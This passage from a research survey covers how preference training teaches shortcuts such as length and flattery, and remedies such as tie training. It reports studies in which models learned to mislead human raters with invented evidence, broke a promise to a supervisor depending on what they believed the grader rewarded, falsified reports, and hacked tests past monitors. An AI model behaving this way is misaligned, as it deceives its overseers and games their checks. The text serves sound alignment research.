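Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular alternative that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The loss has the same form, so the model can learn the same shortcuts.

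### How often people choose against the shortcut

Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between answers from two models. Driss and colleagues examined 155,577 of its comparisons, excluding ties, and found that people preferred the shorter answer in 40.3% of them.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a collection of preference datasets. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon.

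Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much answers agreed with the user in three datasets. A language model graded each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user's claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). The share of pairs with equal grades ranged from 39.6% in HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices published by Anthropic, to 69.8% in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. People preferred the answer with the lower grade in 24.9% of all pairs in HH-RLHF, 19.8% in Chatbot Arena and 14.3% in Community Alignment.

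The table leaves out pairs with equal grades or the same formatting, to make the figures easier to compare.

| Preference data | Shortcut | People chose against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Longer answer | About 40% |
| Skywork | Structured answer | 34.5% |
| Skywork | Answer with jargon | 45.6% |
| HH-RLHF | More agreeable answer | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | More agreeable answer | 41% |
| Community Alignment | More agreeable answer | 48% |

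All of these correlations are imperfect and far weaker than the one in Waterbirds, where 5% of the pictures contradict the background rule. The figures are upper limits on the counterexample rate, because people sometimes choose a shorter answer that is also worse. The agreement figures are also rough, because three graders picked the same answer as more agreeable in only 54% to 61% of pairs. All three still found a slight preference for agreement in every dataset.

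The strength of a shortcut varies between datasets. In the data studied in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, so length barely predicted the choice. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a dataset in which the preferred answers were shorter, possibly because the small models that wrote the rejected ones sometimes repeated text until they reached the length limit.

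### Better answers and longer answers

People may choose the longer of two answers because it is better or because it is longer. If they are judging quality, they choose the shorter answer whenever it is better, and those labels contradict the shortcut of preferring longer answers. If they are judging length, the labels follow the shortcut even when the longer answer is worse.

The 40% figure can't tell these cases apart. Suppose two groups of people each compare 1,000 pairs.

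| | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better | Times people chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 600 pairs, all choose the longer | 400 pairs, all choose the shorter | 600 |
| Group 2 | 500 pairs, all choose the longer | 500 pairs, 100 choose the longer | 600 |

Both groups choose the shorter answer 40% of the time. But group 1 labels every conflict case by quality, while group 2 labels a fifth of them by length. Driss and colleagues likewise note that their count doesn't show whether length caused the choices.

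Bharadwaj and colleagues tested one feature at a time by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the content the same. They collected people's judgements on 100 pairs for each feature. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, while the reward model tended to score them higher. The reward model seems to have learned a preference that people don't share from a weak pattern in its training data.

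Lists were an exception, because the reward models' scores favored them about as much as people did. Whether a list counts as a shortcut therefore depends on whether the designers consider easy reading part of a good answer.

Flattery is harder to assess because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore also graded whether the user's claim was valid. The next table shows the more agreeable answer's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

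| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Chatbot Arena, people favoured agreement even more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter than when the user was right about a fact. Many of the labels for those mistaken claims presumably follow the shortcut of favouring agreement. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such mistaken claims.

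Other evidence suggests that labels sometimes follow the shortcut. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of people's choices, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in medical comparisons were systematically longer but no better on the qualities that matter most for patient safety.

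### What happens when people reward agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the case in which people's choices favour agreement with a mistaken user. Only pairs with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer can teach the reward model which kind to prefer. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices exactly, agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones when the average log-odds that the agreeing answer is chosen are positive.

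Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with a correction even if the reward model favours the correction on average. Suppose that nine of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth loses 99% of the time. Their average log-odds of winning are $0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.60=-0.09$, so the reward model would slightly favour the correction on average.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They also generated several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates increased, agreement with the mistake rose on the questions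 where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest.

They conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, since the rater may then share the misconception. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where users do this, fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

### Why more comparisons may not help

Even if people judge only quality, a model may learn the shortcut. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study this for DPO under three main assumptions:

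1. The model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
2. Some features determine quality and the others are spurious. Changing a spurious feature alone would not change people's preferences.
3. The learned score differences stay small, so the model's predictions remain close to 50%.

Take one quality feature and one spurious feature, such as length. Let $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_s$ be the amounts by which the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one in quality and in length. With unlimited data, training changes the weight on length by

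$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s]-\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s^2]-\mathbb{E}[\Delta_c\Delta_s]^2}$$

where $\beta$ is a DPO setting. The first term in the numerator is nonzero if chosen answers are longer on average, and the second if differences in length go together with differences in quality. Their Theorem 4.1 states that either condition generically produces a nonzero weight. The formula doesn't contain the number of comparisons, so collecting more from the same source only brings the model closer to this value. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, emphasise that this can happen without any mislabelled comparisons.

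The word "generically" is needed because the two terms cancel if people choose with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for a score based on the quality feature alone. Unlimited data would then leave the weight on length unchanged. But a real model measures quality imperfectly, so length usually still helps it predict the choice.

When the relationship between length and quality changes, part of the resulting error remains no matter how much data the model was trained on (Theorem 5.3). In an experiment with a small neural network, accuracy on pairs with the spurious correlation reversed stayed at about 25% even as the researchers added training data.

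### Training on ties

Developers can add counterexamples for a shortcut they know about. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by rewriting rejected answers to contain the unwanted feature, then training reward models on the new pairs. The models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The rate rose slightly for structure and flattery because the correction went too far.

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties instead, meaning pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. A coin flip decides which answer to label as preferred, so the training loss needs no change. If the model's score difference on a tie is $m$, the average loss over the two possible labels is

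$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This loss is 0.69 at $m=0$ and 1.13 at $m=2$, so training pushes the difference towards zero. The answers are equal in quality, so the model can reduce the difference only by relying less on the features that distinguish them. A tie teaches the model that length makes no difference, whereas an added counterexample teaches it that shorter is better.

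Under the same assumptions and some technical conditions, Theorem 6.2 states that ties reduce reliance on spurious features. In a simple case where all spurious features vary equally and independently, the weights shrink to at most this fraction of their original size:

$$\frac{p\,v}{p\,v+(1-p)\,t}$$

Here $p$ is the share of training pairs that are ordinary comparisons, $v$ measures how much the spurious features differ within those pairs, and $t$ measures how much they differ within ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and $t$ is five times $v$, the fraction is 0.375.

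The researchers also fine-tuned a language model to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Spurious details, such as building age and lobby size, also correlated with quality in the training data.

| Test data | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| No correlation | 74.0% | 82.9% |
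| Reversed correlation | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Ties can counteract a spurious feature that developers haven't identified, as long as the two answers in some ties differ in that feature. People already produce candidate ties when they rate two answers as equally good, but developers may discard them, as Driss and colleagues did with the Chatbot Arena data.

### Selective Tie Learning

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the ties that most reduce the model's reliance on spurious features.

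They take the preferred answer from an ordinary pair and make a copy with different spurious features. The original and the copy form a tie. They train a first model on the ordinary comparisons and use it to rank the ties, then train a new model from the same starting point on the comparisons and the top-ranked ties. Like JTT, this method uses a first model's mistakes to decide what the second model trains on.

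They test two ways of ranking the ties. The first estimates each tie's influence, which is how much adding it would change the model's reliance on spurious features. This takes a lot of computation because it uses gradients and the curvature of the loss. The second picks the ties with the largest score difference $m$, ignoring its sign. If the spurious differences follow a bell curve with the same pattern of variation as in the training data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. The expected benefit of a tie with a score difference of 3 is then about six times that of a tie with a difference of 1.

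The researchers tested both methods on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, using a version of the hotel task and a second task with emojis. In the emoji task, the safer of two answers was always preferred. The safer answer usually had more emojis than the other in training and fewer in the test. The table gives accuracy after adding 500 ties, measured with the correlation reversed.

| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest score differences |
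|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The method that needed less computation matched the influence estimates on hotels and beat them on emojis, so the extra calculations brought no clear benefit.

In these controlled tests, the researchers knew the spurious features and could edit them without affecting quality. It is harder to make an answer shorter or less flattering without changing its quality. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural preference data and how many to use.

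Tie training also depends on people recognising which answers are equally good. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader described a developer who can't observe quality and has to rely on how good an answer looks after careful inspection. According to the reply, ties can't take training beyond that careful judgement, but they can still reduce reliance on how good an answer looks at a glance. If people judge answers by how much they like them instead of by quality, they may rate a flattering wrong answer and a blunt correct one as equally good. Training on that pair as a tie would teach the model to value flattering the user as much as correcting them.

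## Evaluator approval and actual quality

Length and flattery are features of an answer, so a developer can write answers in which they conflict with quality. A model could also learn the more general shortcut of producing whatever the evaluator will approve. No label contradicts this shortcut, because the labels record what the evaluator approved.

Here quality is the intended feature and approval is the shortcut. The conflict cases are bad answers the evaluator would approve and good answers the evaluator would reject. Approval always matches the label, but the correlation is complete only if quality always matches it too. If the evaluator has made mistakes, quality doesn't match every label and the correlation isn't complete.

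### Three kinds of training set

Suppose an evaluator has judged 1,000 answers. The table counts the training mistakes of two rules, one that judges answers by their quality and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict.

| Training labels | Mistakes, quality rule | Mistakes, approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator is right about every answer | 0 | 0 |
| The evaluator is wrong about 50 answers, and so are the labels | 50 | 0 |
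| The same, but a better check of 200 random answers has corrected 10 labels | 40 | 10 |

If the evaluator is always right during training, aiming for approval and aiming for quality both fit the data perfectly. The correlation is complete, as in Waterbirds without its counterexamples. A model with either aim then does good work throughout training. The two differ only later, on answers that the evaluator would misjudge.

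If the evaluator is wrong about 50 answers, α is still zero and the labels favour the shortcut, just as they would if the conflict cases in Waterbirds were labelled by background. JTT would make this worse if its first model judged by quality. That model would misclassify exactly those 50 answers, and upweighting them by a factor of 19 would lower the quality rule's accuracy from 95% to 50%, while the approval rule's accuracy would stay at 100%. If the first model predicted approval instead, it would make no mistakes, and JTT would have nothing to upweight.

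In the last row of the table, someone has checked a fifth of the answers by a better method, perhaps by running programs that the evaluator had only read. This provides true counterexamples, and α is now 1%. But the 40 uncorrected mistakes outnumber the 10 corrections, so ordinary training would still favour approval. To reverse this, the developer has to weight each checked answer more than four times as heavily as an unchecked one, or train only on the checked answers.

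### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the original argument in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the security cameras will show after a series of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video still looks fine. But the predictor may represent the theft internally, because that information helps it forecast what happens next.

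To get at this information, the developers train a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on situations that people can judge correctly. At least two very different reporters fit all of these answers:

- A direct translator works out from the predictor's state whether the diamond is there, and reports that.
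- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every training question. But when the thief hangs up the picture, the direct translator reports a theft and the human simulator reports that all is well. If people misjudged some training questions, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does.

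Much of the paper proposes ways to favour the direct translator and describes a situation in which each would fail. Better tools let human judges answer harder questions, but a reporter could learn to simulate a judge who has those tools. Preferring the simpler reporter works only if translating is simpler than simulating what a person would believe, which might not be true if the predictor describes the world in terms very unlike human ones. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, since translating from an enormous predictor could be slow.

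Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal with a single plausible failure. Their argument therefore doesn't establish how likely a real network is to become a human simulator. The later impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues doesn't establish this either.

### Models that learned to mislead raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed what can happen when training rewards answers that evaluators mistakenly approve. The researchers gave people about 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. They knew the right answers, so they could check these judgments.

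After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for programming. On the reading questions, the models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read, and some faulty programs passed the evaluators' own tests.

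These were small models by 2026 standards, and evaluators with more time would have caught more mistakes. The result still illustrates how reinforcement learning can make conflict cases more common. A language model trains on answers it generates, so if evaluators approve misleading answers, it produces more of them. A Waterbirds classifier, by contrast, trains on a fixed set of pictures and can't add waterbirds on land to it.

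### Students that outperform their supervisors

Flawed labels don't always teach a model to copy the flaws. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the strong student recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

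The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. With a supervisor score of 60%, a ceiling of 90% and a student score of 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

When GPT-4 was trained on standard language tasks using labels from a GPT-2-level model, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Adding a loss term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even when they disagreed with the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But on data for training ChatGPT's reward model, plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10%. Of the tasks studied, this one is the closest to learning from people's approval.

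A rule that reproduces the supervisor's verdicts fits every one of these labels, yet the students often departed from it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) give one explanation in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They prove, for predictions of a number under squared error, that

$$\text{student's error}\ \le\ \text{supervisor's error}-\text{disagreement between student and supervisor}$$

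The proof assumes that the rules available to the student include the true one, and that any average of two available rules is also available. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the trained student differs from the supervisor's labels by 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student does better than the supervisor because it can't reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes. If it can reproduce them all, it matches the supervisor's labels exactly, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

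This makes the encouraging results hard to apply to human evaluators. Burns and colleagues warn that a strong model may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because pretraining on human text teaches it a lot about how people think. They also note that pretraining data contain many examples of people doing the tested tasks well, so the results could be better than they would be for tasks beyond human ability.

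Later experiments had mixed results. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. So correct labels on easy work can be enough for a model to learn the skill. But Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, found that strong student models could behave well in areas their weak supervisor knew about and badly in areas it didn't, and that the problem grew with the difference in ability.

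### Measurement tampering

Developers can also replace the human evaluator with instruments, such as sensors or software tests. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built test sets for detecting tampering with such instruments in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example includes several measurements of an outcome, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. The measurements are always accurate on a trusted set of easier examples, but an agent may have tampered with them on an untrusted set of harder examples to hide a bad outcome. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones among the examples where every measurement is positive.

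In the trusted set, the measurements correlate completely with the outcome, while the untrusted set contains conflict cases. ACE, the method with disagreeing heads, was designed for this situation. Daniels and colleagues tested it on two of the datasets, a version of the vault story and a set of generated stories. They gave ACE the trusted labels and treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled. About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake successes.

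They also used the fact that the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so whenever measurement and outcome disagree, the outcome is bad. From this they knew how to train the disagreeing heads and which one to keep, without labelling any conflict cases. With ordinary evaluators, a disagreement doesn't guarantee a bad outcome, because they sometimes reject good work as well as approve bad work.

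A probe for signs of tampering performed best on both datasets, with an AUC of 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the vault. It fell further behind on the stories, though it still clearly beat the simpler baselines and DivDis. Daniels and colleagues caution against comparing these figures with those from the original benchmark, where the same probe scored 0.95 and 0.86.

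The probe depends on examples with both positive and negative measurements, which suggest a failed attempt at tampering. ACE doesn't need such examples, so it could still work on an agent skilled enough to fool every sensor at once. But the untrusted examples are also harder than the trusted ones, so ACE's heads might learn to disagree based on difficulty instead of tampering.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

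In reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, the evaluator is often an automated grader. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves identically to one that does what it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what the model believes about the grader, without waiting for the grader to make a mistake.

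They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a copy uses feature $f$ when the grader favours $f$ and the other party opposes it, the measure is

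$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive value means the model follows the grader's preference when it conflicts with the users'. The conflict matters because a model that had read only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it, and write comprehensions to please users.

To check their measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The measure mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four groups of tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's leaning towards the grader.

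They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tests, the preference for the grader over every other party grew between the early and late stages. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so it is unlikely that the preference for the grader grew only because later versions were better at absorbing documents.

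A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
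| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The late version could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar result.

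The growth was less clear on two of the main groups of coding tests, and the figures come from training stages without safety training, not from the o3 that OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training for the effect to appear, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

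*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that reasoning, from reward hacking, in which it earns reward through unintended actions. For example, a model might consider writing the expected test results directly into its code, conclude that the grader would notice, and solve the problem properly instead. The model has sought reward without hacking, and the developer sees only good work.

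Learning to cheat and preferring the grader seem to go together. Højmark and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b's average preference for the grader on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught it to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

A reward-seeking model can also be wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI describes cases where a model recognised that it was being tested for alignment but concluded that the test rewarded following instructions, when the intended behaviour was to refuse.

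### Why varied training leaves approval untouched

Moving the coin in CoinRun stops the agent from simply running to the right, but it doesn't prevent the agent from learning a rule such as "do whatever earns reward", which fits every level wherever the coin is.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how traits spread in training by means of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait $z$ changes in proportion to how strongly the trait goes together with reward:

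$$\Delta\bar z\ \propto\ \mathrm{Cov}(\text{reward},z)$$

The paper's toy experiment rewarded actions only for their quality. A trait that was merely correlated with quality became more common, and a trait that was negatively correlated with it became rarer. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread.

Suppose that answer length has a covariance of 0.2 with reward in one kind of task and zero in nine others. If training covers all ten equally, the average covariance is 0.02, and adding a few tasks that penalize long answers would make it negative. Aiming for the grader's approval has a positive covariance with reward in all ten. More varied training therefore weakens the narrow shortcut of writing long answers, but not the general shortcut of seeking approval.

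Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring such training pressures. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. As the number of environments grows, the model gets less practice at tricks that work in only one of them. If 10,000 training problems are split evenly across ten environments, the model can practise each local trick 1,000 times, but with 1,000 environments it can practise each one only ten times. In both cases, working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 10,000 problems.

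In a separate toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that enough variety can overcome even a very low initial probability of reward-seeking. Plotting that probability against the variety needed, both on logarithmic scales, gives a roughly straight line.

Like reward-seeking, doing what the developers intend is a general strategy, so variety should favour both over local tricks. But variety doesn't favour one of them over the other. They earn the same reward if the grader is always right, and reward-seeking earns slightly more if the grader makes mistakes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training, so ruling it out would still leave others.

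### Better checks

Developers can argue that approval is a shortcut only because the evaluator makes mistakes. If a more accurate check replaces the evaluator, some labels will contradict the old verdicts, and a model that only predicts those verdicts will lose reward.

This separates quality from the old evaluator's approval, but quality is still correlated with the better check's verdict. If the model can tell which answers will get the better check, it can do careful work on those and persuasive work on the rest. Random checks that the model can't anticipate prevent this during training.

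Repeated use of a check can also weaken it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising every hack an automated monitor detects can teach a model hacks that the monitor misses. Their method, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this also prevented hacks that the monitor hadn't detected, while the model still learned the intended task. The method is promising because it uses known conflict cases to locate a behaviour, so the monitor doesn't have to catch every instance. So far they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

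Højmark and colleagues also argue that when developers train against bad behaviour, a reward-seeking model may learn only that this behaviour no longer earns reward in that setting. The behaviour then disappears from the tests, but the model still follows the grader. Their measure avoids this problem as long as nobody trains on it, because it changes the model's beliefs instead of adding another grade.

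### Several evaluators

Disagreement between evaluators can reveal mistakes without anyone knowing the right answers. Suppose three evaluators each misjudge 5% of answers, independently of one another. The chance that at least two are wrong about the same answer is

$$3\times0.05^2\times0.95+0.05^3\approx0.7\%$$

In 1,000 answers, the majority verdict would be wrong about 7 times, compared with 50 for one evaluator. The majority label would then be right in most cases where the evaluators disagree, and those cases would be counterexamples to the rule "predict the first evaluator".

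The calculation assumes that the evaluators' mistakes are independent. If 30 of the 1,000 answers are persuasive enough to fool every evaluator, the majority is wrong about all 30 and nobody disagrees. Training on approval tends to produce such answers, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The measurement-tampering probe has the same weakness, because an agent that fools every sensor leaves no mixed readings.

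### What pretraining contributes

Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns from a lot of text in which people do honest work. This could lead it to pursue quality rather than evaluator approval when the training data doesn't distinguish the two. Geodesic, a research group, uses a toy model to show how the strategies a model starts with affect what it learns in reinforcement learning, including through a rich-get-richer effect.

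How long such a head start lasts depends on the grader's mistakes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviours change from two quantities, how common each is before reinforcement learning and how much advantage it has under the reward. A related equation for the reward itself predicted the gains of its different components with a correlation of 0.79 across 318 training runs. In a simplified version with two competing strategies, the odds change by a constant factor per batch:

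$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{approval}}(t)}{\pi_{\text{quality}}(t)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{approval}}(0)}{\pi_{\text{quality}}(0)}+s\,t$$

Here $\pi$ is how often the model uses each strategy, $t$ is the number of batches, and $s$ reflects how much more reward the approval strategy earns. Suppose the model initially uses the quality strategy 99 times as often as the approval strategy. If the grader is always right, $s$ is zero and the odds never change. If the grader's mistakes make $s=0.001$, the model uses the two strategies equally often after about 4,600 batches. If $s=0.01$, this takes about 460 batches.

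If this account is right, good pretraining helps most when the evaluator makes no mistakes that the model can exploit. When the evaluator does make such mistakes, more training gradually removes the benefit. The o3 results fit this account, but they don't show how much of the change came from grader mistakes. The model may also have learned more about graders, which would make the approval strategy easier to carry out.

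Developers can also reduce $s$ without improving the grader by using inoculation prompting. They tell the model during training that the behaviour the grader wrongly rewards is acceptable for this task. Passing the tests by a trick then counts as following the instructions, so a model that does what its developers ask no longer gets less reward than one that seeks approval. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy and cite evidence that models trained this way can still generalise badly.
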